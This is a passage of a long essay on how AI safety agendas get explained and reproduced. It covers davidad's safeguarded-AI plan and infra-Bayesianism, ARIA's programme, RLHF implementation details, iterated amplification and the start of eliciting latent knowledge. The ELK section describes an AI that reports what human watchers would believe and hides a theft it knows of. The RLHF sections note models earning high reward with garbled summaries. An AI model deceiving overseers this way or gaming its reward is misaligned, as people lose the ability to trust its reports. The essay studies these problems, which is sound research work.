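Kolly and Segerie list the hypotheses the plan depends on: that people can build a good enough world model, find a sufficient set of prohibitions, prove things about so large a system, and train AIs to respect time limits. They give what evidence they have, reporting for example that the best methods for verifying neural networks could handle about 100 neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that checkers for AIs trained by trial and error could still handle only simple environments. They also list their own objections, including that the leading companies might have to stop building larger models for a year or more while the work was done.

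The world model drew the most disagreement. davidad thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie wrote that "we only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels". A commenter with years of experience in such simulations replied that predicting how atoms move in a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Another commenter expected the project to take about 60 years instead of six.

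Part of this disagreement may come from how the explainer describes the model. Kolly and Segerie compare it to an ultra-realistic video game, and to a combination of Google Earth and two actual games. These comparisons suggest a copy of the world in full detail. Another reader took the model to be "more like a very coarse projection of the world than a simulation", which would make the nanometre cube much less of a problem. Kolly and Segerie also write that the model can leave out the microscopic level most of the time, so their text supports both readings. A writer can hardly explain an unbuilt machine without comparing it to something, but should say which features of the comparison to ignore.

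One commenter, who began by saying they didn't understand what "a formal world model" meant, asked about a small case. If you wanted only a screen that reliably shows which program is running on your computer, would the formal model have to include every undiscovered security flaw? Someone replied that the AI could be penalised for any action that the model can't show to be harmless, so nobody would need to prove that the computer has no flaws. The commenter found this easier to imagine, but doubted that anyone could do it soon for an AI doing useful work. The explainer contains no example like this.

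### Answers that davidad gave only in conversation

Another commenter had spent more than 20 hours with davidad over two months, much of it on technical questions. They said he had "cached answers" to a surprising number of detailed questions about his agenda, as though he had worked them out in advance. They afterwards wanted to put a lot of resources into the plan, though they gave it only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of becoming a credible alternative to scaling up language models within a couple of years.

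A sceptic's account agrees with this one. After talking to davidad in person, the sceptic said that davidad often had more specific tricks and proposals than the explainer contained. These helped the sceptic understand the plan but didn't make it much more convincing. The sceptic wanted either an explanation of how the method would apply to a factory in which AIs build robots or to a household robot doing chores, or an admission that such uses were out of scope.

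Most of this was concealed knowledge in Collins's sense. A writer could have collected it by asking davidad about a list of cases like the factory and publishing his answers. Kolly and Segerie wrote that the plan was "heavily tied to the vision of its inventor", and they listed this among their reasons for hope because he was knowledgeable and open to discussion.

### Judging an action by its worst case

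davidad wanted to write the world model using infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decisions developed by Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborator Alex Appel. This gave his explainers a second agenda to explain inside the first. They report Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood the posts that set the theory out.

An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. This works well if one of the hypotheses is true. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb gives an example of what can happen when none of them is. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and tries to estimate it, but the coin actually lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. The estimate keeps swinging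 between roughly one third and two thirds, and at the end of each run it favours the side that is about to stop coming up. An AI in the real world is in a similar position, because the world contains the AI and much else, and is too complicated for any hypothesis on the AI's list to describe exactly.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, a condition called Knightian uncertainty. It calculates an action's expected result under each member and judges the action by the lowest of these results.

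Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Kosoy illustrate this with two environments in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it says. When the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The expected rewards are:

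| What the agent does | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the side it saw | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Names the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always says "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian who thought the environments equally likely would rate the first and last rows the same, because both average 0.625. An infra-Bayesian agent always says "tails", because that guarantees 0.5.

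The difficulty comes after the coin has landed. If it lands heads, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 and 1. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its own plan. Appel and Kosoy solve this by also counting what the agent would have earned had the coin landed tails, which contributes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When these amounts are added to the heads payoffs, weighted by the 0.5 probability of heads, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. Saying "tails" now has the better worst case, so the agent sticks to it. A set of probability distributions cannot record the added amounts, which is one reason the full theory uses more complicated objects.

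An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and can still give ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses. Readers easily miss this limit. In *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning*, someone with a background in theoretical physics asked whether an agent that always assumes it lives in the worst of all possible worlds would think learning pointless. A reply under the original posts gave the example of a gambler who is 95 per cent sure that a game is normal and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that anything might happen, including a meteor strike. If two bets are worth 0.6 and 0.4 in the normal game, and both are worth 0 in the other case, their overall values are 0.57 and 0.38. The gambler still chooses the first bet, because a hypothesis under which both bets are worth the same doesn't affect which one is better.

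### From Shimi's map to Gelb's course

The original posts began as an attempt to explain an earlier idea. Appel thought Kosoy's scattered posts on it deserved a short write-up in one place, but the mathematics didn't quite work when they looked into the details. Kosoy then found a more general theory, and the write-up took five months. Appel typed everything up, but almost all of the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's. This illustrates Olah and Carter's point that explaining an idea can transform it. The result was still hard to read. One forum reviewer called it their favourite work of its kind from 2020 "without actually understanding it".

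Adam Shimi wrote the first substantial guide, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021). He simplified the subject by giving an overview and then following one line of ideas to decision problems in which another party predicts what you will do. Kosoy and Appel answered all his questions and commented on the post. Even so, he expected a careful reading to take between two hours and a whole afternoon.

Two months later, Kosoy explained the theory herself in an interview on AXRP. The host offered the interview as context for the posts, not a replacement. A newsletter writer said it had finally helped them understand the posts well enough to write a summary.

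In March 2022 the project advertised for someone to produce teaching material. Morgan Rogers shared the notice on a mathematics forum in *Infrabayesianism* (2022), observing that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could use. By then Appel had started a "living textbook" and a set of exercises for rebuilding much of the theory from scratch. Appel thought people would learn more from these than from "slogging through the old posts", though the exercises contain little about why anyone would want the theory. They were also hard to improve, because only someone who had worked through all of them could give useful feedback.

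Other people kept writing introductions. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, which lists posts on the subject, includes the seven-minute *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), a "distillation" by Thomas Larsen limited to two topics, and a series of videos for beginners. David Matolcsi wrote a long critical review in 2023 and followed it with *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. That August another writer posted an explanation of about 12,000 words with "lots of math". The list doesn't show whether Kosoy reviewed any of these. The existing explanations evidently didn't suit everybody, since Wentworth offered $500 for one in the language of game theory. A reader who knew some linear algebra commented under one of the explainers that they could follow neither it nor the original.

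Gelb's 2025 series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, has the best claim to be the standard introduction. MIRI commissioned it, and Kosoy commented on the first part and suggested its mathematical examples. In one of them, two yes-or-no questions each have an even chance of either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask, and a player can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who believes that his bets don't affect the answers, thinks this is a good offer. But Omega can predict him and always asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his expected result is

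0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475,

a loss of about 48 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes every way Omega might choose in her set of distributions. She sees that any bet has a negative worst case, and declines.

Gelb begins with this story, then teaches ordinary learning theory before generalising it. Gelb says openly that the generalisation uses only well-behaved sets of probability distributions "for mathematical simplicity". These sets are enough for Ingrid's decision, but the generalisation leaves out the more general objects that Appel and Kosoy introduced to keep count of rewards in cases that didn't happen. This is a sensible simplification for a beginner.

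Appel and Kosoy have since added a note to their original introduction, saying that its notation is obsolete and recommending Gelb's series, which is a stronger endorsement than most explainers get. Readers' comments suggest that the series conveys the motivation well and the details less reliably. One reader called the first part the best explanation they had seen. Another commented on the third part that the first two had led them to expect a different role for sets of distributions in measuring how well an agent learns. They suggested an alternative but were told that it didn't address the central problem (a true hypothesis missing from the list) at all.

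### The "infra-Bayesian Super Mario"

Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size when they wrote their explainer, so the annex proposed a small one. A roadmap for the third quarter of 2023 included building a toy "infra-Bayesian 'Super Mario'" and then applying the same method to electricity grids.

About two years later, a comment under the explainer went through the roadmap stage by stage. The commenter was evidently one of its two authors, since they recalled how much "we tried to elicit" from davidad. They praised him for building coalitions and raising money. But of the first four research projects, one was under way, another had more or less happened without him, and the commenter marked the other two, including the Super Mario one, "Nope". They called the complete lack of prototypes their "number one concern" and said it kept them from recommending more agendas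 of this kind to policymakers. Somebody should have built the toy by then unless it was hard to build, in which case people needed to know that.

A more basic problem was that some readers couldn't tell what the phrase meant. One, who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year, replied that they had "no idea what this could possibly mean". When the explainer came out, they had asked Kosoy, and she couldn't guess either. Yet Kolly and Segerie had thanked Kosoy for her comments, and davidad had proofread the text. Another commenter guessed that the phrase meant testing the plan's safeguards in a video game.

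The toy might have had a player cross a gap without knowing which of two widths it has. A running jump succeeds 99 per cent of the time at one width and 85 per cent at the other, while a slow route over a bridge succeeds 90 per cent of the time at either width. A Bayesian who thought the widths equally likely would jump, with a 92 per cent chance of success. An infra-Bayesian would take the bridge, and a model checker could then try to prove that the player falls at most one time in ten. I am also guessing that davidad had something like this in mind. He could have settled the question with a paragraph describing one level of the game, one fact the AI doesn't know and one property to prove.

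### The plan as a British research programme

davidad took his ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, as director of a programme called Safeguarded AI. It was less sweeping than the 2023 plan from the start. At the launch in 2024, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* described a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AIs within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. A model of a grid is a much smaller undertaking than a model of the world.

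The programme originally had three parts: a platform for formal models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning work. davidad explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He had told colleagues that they would more likely than not select no team, and one asked why they didn't just stop.

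Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the revised programme in May. Compared with the 2023 plan, it looks like this:

| In the 2023 plan | By 2026 |
|---|---|
| One formal model of the world, at many scales | Changed: a common mathematical language for modelling particular systems |
| Infra-Bayesian uncertainty | Kept in a looser form, with room for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty |
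| Formal specifications and checkable proofs | Kept, and now the centre of the programme |
| Version control for models, and bargaining between stakeholders | Kept as research topics |
| Training an AI inside the world model | Dropped as a separate funding area, with £18 million moved to tools |
| An international coalition to deploy powerful AI this way | Dropped as the main route to safety, in favour of making society more resilient |

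The purpose of the surviving parts has also changed, from mainly verifying a powerful AI's own strategy in 2023 to mostly verifying what AIs produce in 2026, starting with security software. An AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. People don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to make sure the specification describes what they want. That is still difficult, and Ammann makes helping people write and audit specifications a separate research area.

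Parts of the system exist, but the whole plan has not been demonstrated. One funded team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. A later funding call asked for self-contained prototypes that would extend the Safeguarded AI workflow beyond an existing example to settings such as Atari games, which is close to what the retrospective comment called for. By October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed eight new cybersecurity projects, including work on code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA had also abandoned a planned second round for physical systems such as power grids. Neither that page nor Ammann's thesis describes a finished gatekeeper, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

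davidad is now the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director. She has since restated his agenda under her own name and changed it, so she plainly meets the highest standard of transfer. But she had helped to run the programme since before it began, and learnt the agenda by working beside him. The explainer's clearest known success is more modest. One reader said that it was among their first introductions to the plan, convinced them that it was "maybe not impossible", and led them to work on a joint position paper supporting it.

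## Releasing code that others can run: learning from human feedback

Kolly and Segerie had no working version of davidad's system to check their account against. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, is easier to check because people can run it. OpenAI released a program with its first RLHF paper in 2019. A reference implementation like this has to specify many steps that a paper can skip. It also preserves any mistakes its programmers made, without marking them as mistakes.

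### Predicting what a person will prefer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained AIs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without telling them the score. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy, the network that chooses actions, tries things out and learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
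3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. Its predictions supply the reward in the first process.

If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to clips A and B, it predicts that the person will choose A with probability

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the model gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. That chance would be 50 per cent if the rewards were equal and 95 per cent if A's reward were 3 higher than B's. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's choices more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the model had given the choice a lower probability.

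Only the difference between the rewards matters. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73 per cent probability as rewards of 2 and 1, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them. They explain this in two sentences of the main text.

The method needs little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

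With language models, developers usually begin by training the model on examples written by people. They then train a reward model on comparisons of its outputs, and finally train the language model to earn that reward. The last stage often uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward also includes a penalty:

reward = score from the reward model − β × KL,

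where KL measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from where they were before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the language model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

### Rahtz's eight months

Matthew Rahtz tried to reproduce the 2017 paper as a side project and described the experience in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He expected it to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight. He rented computers for about $850, including graphics processors for 442 hours, and also used his university's machines. Getting the program to work in even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

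The fault that held him up longest was in how he normalised rewards and pixel data. The video frames went to both the policy and the reward model, and he had forgotten to normalise them for the reward model. He puzzled over the failed runs for a couple of months, with no obvious reason to suspect the reward model because it was predicting choices accurately. But accuracy depends only on whether the preferred clip gets the higher reward. A model that gave two clips rewards of 0.002 and 0.001 would be as accurate as one that gave them 2 and 1, but the policy would receive a very different signal.

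He found the cause by investigating why training had unexpectedly improved a lot when he gave the networks the difference between successive frames. Taking the difference sets the unchanging background to zero, which suggested that the raw pixel values were the problem.

Another fault involved dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The reward model runs each clip in a pair through a copy of the same network, and both copies should have the same parts switched off, but Rahtz had let them differ. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the reward model's accuracy looked the same.

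He also learned late that one successful run proved very little. On the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, he reran three copies of a job that had worked, and only one succeeded. The copies differed only in their seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. If a correct program succeeds a third of the time, someone who tries it three times has a 30 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and would then probably look for a fault that isn't there. The problem was widespread at the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) reported that randomness in the test environments, combined with variation in the methods themselves, made published results difficult to interpret.

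Rahtz left out one part of the paper's method, even though it was described in plain English. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. Rahtz could not see how to implement this in a way that would affect training, and a line of code would have shown him. The natural reading is to replace P, the predicted probability that the person prefers A, with 0.9 × P + 0.05, which does affect training. Suppose the model scores A 5 higher than B and the person picks B. With the original formula, this choice counts as strong evidence that the model is wrong. With the adjusted one, it pushes the rewards only about a ninth as hard, because it may well have been a mistake.

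Rahtz still got agents to learn Pong and a driving game without this adjustment and without several other features of the original, such as averaging a group of reward models. He had wanted to get better at research, but felt he had become a better engineer and not a much better researcher. He thought reading influential papers and writing summaries and critiques of them might have helped him more. Building what an agenda proposes may therefore be an inefficient way to learn the reasons behind it for a reader who wants to extend it.

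### Rebuilding OpenAI's programs

Unlike Rahtz, who had worked from a paper, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra had OpenAI's 2019 code. They rebuilt it in current software and described it in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a post on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Their version closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on two tasks, continuing a text in a positive tone and continuing one in vividly descriptive language. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted the post as a poster in 2024, which gave it some of the academic credit that Olah and Carter had found lacking for explanatory work.

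They first had to run the original program for comparison, which was difficult after four years. Part of OpenAI's data was lost or corrupted, so they used similar data. The program relied on an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that did not work with newer graphics processors, and it needed more memory than most older ones had. The only machine they found for rent that could run it cost about $31 an hour. OpenAI had also used the program for summarising, and one run of that task took almost four days and cost about $3,000. They gave up on reproducing the summarising results because training was slow and kept going wrong.

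In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) returned to summarising, this time using OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. A language model judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. As OpenAI had found, larger models did better. The paper lists 25 details that someone repeating the work would need. The following three examples, taken from both studies, differ in how much they matter.

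### Where to put zero

The 2019 program multiplies a reward model's raw output by one number and adds another, so that the rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the raw rewards average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the program halves each one and subtracts 2.5, so a raw 9 becomes 2. It normalizes the rewards this way before and after training the reward model, using text from the original language model, which stays fixed.

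Doubling every score while keeping β the same would halve the relative weight of the penalty for drifting, so the scale of the scores matters. The position of zero also matters, because some outputs receive a fixed score. The 2019 program gives −1 to an output with no full stop in the right place, and the 2024 reproduction gives −1 to a summary that never ends. This works as a punishment only if normal summaries score above −1. Huang and colleagues made that likely by shifting the rewards so that human-written summaries average 0. But two of the sample summaries in their paper ended properly and still scored below −3 on the largest reward model, so a summary that never ended would have received a higher score than either.

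Neither study reports what happens without this step, so the closest we have to a measurement of its effect is the couple of months that Rahtz lost. Huang and colleagues tested whitening, a related step that rescales the rewards again within each batch. It made the summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. This drop in preference mostly disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length, so whitening seems to have affected length more than quality.

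### Padding

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train on several texts at once, a program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all are the same length, and makes the model ignore them. Some models come without a padding token, so programmers commonly reuse the end-of-text token for padding.

Using the same token for padding and for the end of a text saves a line of code, but the program then ignores the real end marker along with the padding, so the model is never trained to stop. Huang and colleagues report that a model trained this way often keeps producing text. They used separate tokens, and their trained models always ended their summaries.

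Another padding detail turned out to be harmless. The program pads on the right when training the reward model and on the left when generating text. Even after the program accounts for this, the largest reward model's scores differ between the two by about 0.0005 on average. Publishing this figure was useful because a careful person could otherwise spend days trying to remove the difference.

### The same setting in two libraries

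The 2023 team was most surprised by a detail in Adam, a standard procedure for updating a network's weights. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) by a measure of their recent size plus a small constant, ε. When the gradients are tiny, ε keeps the updates from becoming too large.

OpenAI used TensorFlow, while the reproduction used PyTorch. Both let the programmer set ε, but they use it differently. TensorFlow keeps ε constant, while PyTorch's formula is equivalent to multiplying it by √(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of updates so far and β₂ is usually 0.999. PyTorch's effective ε is therefore only 3 per cent of the stated value at the first update, 31 per cent at the hundredth and 80 per cent at the thousandth. Someone who copies the setting from TensorFlow to PyTorch gets larger updates early in training.

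Hugging Face measured the effect by training on OpenAI's own recorded outputs and rewards, then comparing the results after two passes.

| | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in any token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |
| Share of updates that hit PPO's limit | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Variance of the changes in log probability | 0.0007 | 0.0047 | 0.0007 |

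Changing the formula alone nearly restores OpenAI's numbers, as the last column shows, which confirms the diagnosis. Both versions ended up performing about equally well with a small language model, but with a larger one, the model trained with PyTorch's version drifted much further from its starting point in some runs. The 2024 paper gives the same ε but does not list the difference between libraries among its 25 details, which may mean that the difference mattered less in the newer set-up.

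The libraries also calculate variance differently, because one divides by the number of values and the other by one less. The results are 0.067 and 0.075 for the nine numbers in the post's example, but would differ by only 0.01 per cent for 10,000 numbers.

### Choices and accidents

To match OpenAI's curves, the 2023 team had to copy the program's behavior, intended or not. For example, their version also generated text past the end marker, although they believed that OpenAI had dropped this in its later code. Once the copy matches, a programmer can consider which parts to keep, but the published papers offer an answer for only some of them.

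| What the program does | Chosen or accidental? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores an output −1 if it has no full stop in the right place | Chosen | OpenAI's paper calls it a crude way to find the end of a sentence, meant to make people's comparisons easier |
| Uses no dropout when training the policy | Chosen | Stated in OpenAI's paper; dropout would also make the KL penalty unreliable |
| Holds ε constant in Adam | Probably inherited | This is how TensorFlow works |
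| Shuffles the data with the same seed in all eight parallel processes | Probably a mistake | The program gives each process its own seed for other purposes, and the 2023 team suspects a bug |
| Goes through the 2020 training posts about 8.6 times | Unclear | Huang and colleagues inferred it from the number of training examples, calling it an "educated guess" |

Rahtz's dropout fault suggests that simply removing the accidents is risky. A later programmer who corrects the shuffling might improve the results, change nothing or break something that depends on the original shuffling.

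Readers can also use code to correct a paper, though they can misread both. In OpenAI's 2020 paper, the formula for the reward model's starting weights contains 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the network. The code uses 1/√(d + 1), which is about 28 times larger for a network of width 768. Both studies report this as a typo in the paper, but the paper may be giving the variance of a bell curve, as mathematicians often do, while the code gives the standard deviation, as programmers usually do. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the paper and the code would then agree.

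In the 2023 post's worked example, the program mistakenly adds β × KL to the score. This term is a penalty and should be subtracted, as it is in the 2024 paper. With the post's figures, a score of 0.4 rises to about 0.44 when it should fall to about 0.36. Someone who built a program from the printed line would reward the model for drifting. The team's own program presumably subtracts the penalty, since its curves match OpenAI's.

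The two studies, both led by Huang, even seem to give conflicting accounts of OpenAI's 2020 program. According to the 2023 post, it stops generating text at the end marker, while according to the 2024 paper, it continues to a fixed length and then discards everything after the marker. A reader who can't resolve this from an ambiguous sentence could do so by running the program with extra logging.

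### Have newer libraries settled it?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to RLHF that takes readers with some quantitative background through the definitions, data collection and main algorithms. It is now much easier to learn what the method is, but choosing a program to run it is a separate problem.

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested the original implementation of PPO and those in four popular, actively maintained libraries on 56 games. Three of the five did better than a human in half of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15 per cent. Even the three better implementations differed significantly from one another in nine games. Hundal and colleagues traced the gaps mainly to inconsistencies in the code.

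Researchers often ignore such differences. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that had treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. They repeated one of these studies with a different implementation, and two of the three outcomes they tested reversed. Their percentages come from games and don't apply to language models. But RLHF often uses the same algorithm and adds a reward model, padding and a KL penalty, all of which can also go wrong.

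Another approach is to remove the troublesome parts, the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. Popular libraries include it, and it takes less computing power. However, Huang and colleagues found that the rewards implied by a DPO model predicted people's choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suspected several causes and called for more research. DPO's simpler code is easier to share, but it may implement a slightly different method from the one it replaces.

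### What to put in a release

A release should let a stranger find out whether their copy works and, if it doesn't, where it first goes wrong. The cases above suggest including the following:

- **Exact versions and data.** List the version of every library, the type of processor and the memory needed, and include a copy of the data. OpenAI's program outlived both the hardware it suited and part of its data. Documentation of the data matters too. Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model predicted people's choices 77 per cent of the time on one batch of OpenAI's comparisons and 51 per cent on another, and there was little information about what distinguished the batches.
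- **Seeds, including the ones that failed.** If a third of runs succeed, a newcomer needs eight attempts to bring the chance of seeing only failures below 4 per cent. Publishing the success rate tells them not to give up after three.
- **Expected curves and a short test.** Final results take days to reproduce and don't show where a fault lies. The 2023 team saved OpenAI's inputs, outputs and rewards, along with measurements from the first two passes of training, so anyone can check their own updates without completing a full run.
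- **Known failures, with examples.** Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest models earned a higher reward than the others while producing summaries that ran whole sentences together without spaces. The judge preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. A newcomer looking only at the reward curve would have thought these were the best runs.
- **A note on which choices matter.** For each one, the note should give the originators' reason, if they had one, and what happened when they changed it.

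Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper is a good example for the last item, because they removed or replaced parts of their method one at a time and published the results. They reported that choosing clips by how much the reward models disagreed, a feature they had designed, hurt performance on some tasks. They also found that the reward model needs new comparisons throughout training. Without them, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

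Testing 25 details this way, with four seeds for each, would take 100 training runs on top of the ordinary ones, and would still miss details that matter only in combination. Originators can instead test the few they suspect most, mark the others "untested", and note whether they chose each untested detail or just accepted the library's default. Only the originators can easily say which they chose, and recording it takes a few minutes while they still remember.

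## Checking what the code leaves out

A release with all of these notes would let a stranger run a method much as its originators did, but the stranger might still not know what the method was for. Most agendas include claims that nobody can test yet, so researchers write code for the part they can test and explain the rest in a paper or blog post, if at all. People who start from the code can then mistake the testable part for the whole agenda.

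### Amplification with nobody in the loop

The toy experiments on iterated amplification left out most of what makes the agenda a safety proposal. Christiano and colleagues trained an AI, X, on five kinds of question. A program, H, stood in for a person and split the questions into smaller ones for X to answer.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where is an item after 40 shuffles? | Ask where it is after 20, then after 20 more | 7,000 |
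| Chained definitions | What is the value of x, defined as f(y, z)? | Ask for y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sum | What do the values of f add up to over all strings matching 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the answers | 10,000 |
| Labelled trees | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
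| Shortest path | How far is x from y? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The wildcard task shows how X learned. The expression 0\*\*1\*\* has four stars and matches 16 strings of zeros and ones. H can look up the value of f for a single string, so it can answer a one-star question without X. Once X has learned to answer one-star questions, H can answer a two-star question by asking X two of them. Once X can answer three-star questions, H can produce a four-star training example from two of X's answers.

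The researchers trained a second network to imitate H so that they could call H less often, and used that network to generate X's training data. This took about twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers.

The results support only the third of Christiano's three hopes, that amplification makes the supervisor smart enough. On the shuffling task, the team was always more accurate than X alone, so X had a better teacher. The other two hopes are about preserving alignment, which shuffles and sums can't test because they don't involve anyone's wishes.

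The researchers meant X to learn people's goals from how a person combines smaller answers. Their example was comparing two transit system designs, which requires weighing a cheaper fare against more reliable service. In the experiments, however, H only adds two numbers or looks one up. If H had skipped one string in every sum, X would have learned the wrong totals just as readily. The researchers would have noticed because they had the correct answers, but the agenda is meant for tasks where nobody has them.

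Christiano and colleagues list training X only to predict the team's answers as one of their simplifications. They suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the team and train X to maximise it. But a program has to train X in some particular way, so anyone who rebuilt theirs would have built the imitation-only loop. People were already misreading the method as imitation-only before the paper came out, and the paper probably helped to keep that misreading going.

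Working code would have shown which point the researchers meant in the paper's rule for shortest paths. In the printed version, H chooses between two possible first steps, z and another point, by asking how far each is from z. The researchers almost certainly meant y, the destination.

### What became of Ought's examples

Ought, founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, set out to collect evidence on whether people can split up real tasks. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu expected "numerous publicly available examples" if the work succeeded.

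Ought published tools and examples, but its work gradually moved away from Christiano's question. It released software for breaking a question into a tree of smaller ones. In 2020 it reported experiments in which people judged arguments about film reviews, each seeing only a small part of the argument. It later gave the smaller questions to language models. In 2022 it released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a library for writing programs that call a model many times and combine the results. Its best-known product was Elicit, an assistant for finding and summarising research papers, which became a separate company in 2023.

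In Christiano's terms, a program written with this library does amplification without distillation. It may answer a question about a long paper better than a single call to the model would, and a user can inspect the intermediate answers. But nobody has to train a new model on the results, so someone could become very good at splitting tasks this way without encountering the problem of keeping an AI aligned through many rounds of training.

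### Eliciting latent knowledge

By the end of 2021 Christiano was working on a different problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to get a model to report information about the world that training has stored in it, even when its ordinary output doesn't reveal that information.

Christiano and two colleagues illustrated the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the video see nothing wrong. If people train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using cases where they can check the answer, it could score perfectly either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. The two policies give the same answers in every case that people can check, but different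 ones when a theft fools them. The three researchers wanted a method for getting the AI to report what it knows even in the worst case, and ran a contest for proposals.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for the answer to a question in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The method doesn't need answers labeled as right or wrong.

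1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes", and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the final word.
3. Use a probe, a simple formula with adjustable weights, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
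4. Adjust the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe gives at least one of the statements a probability near 0. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

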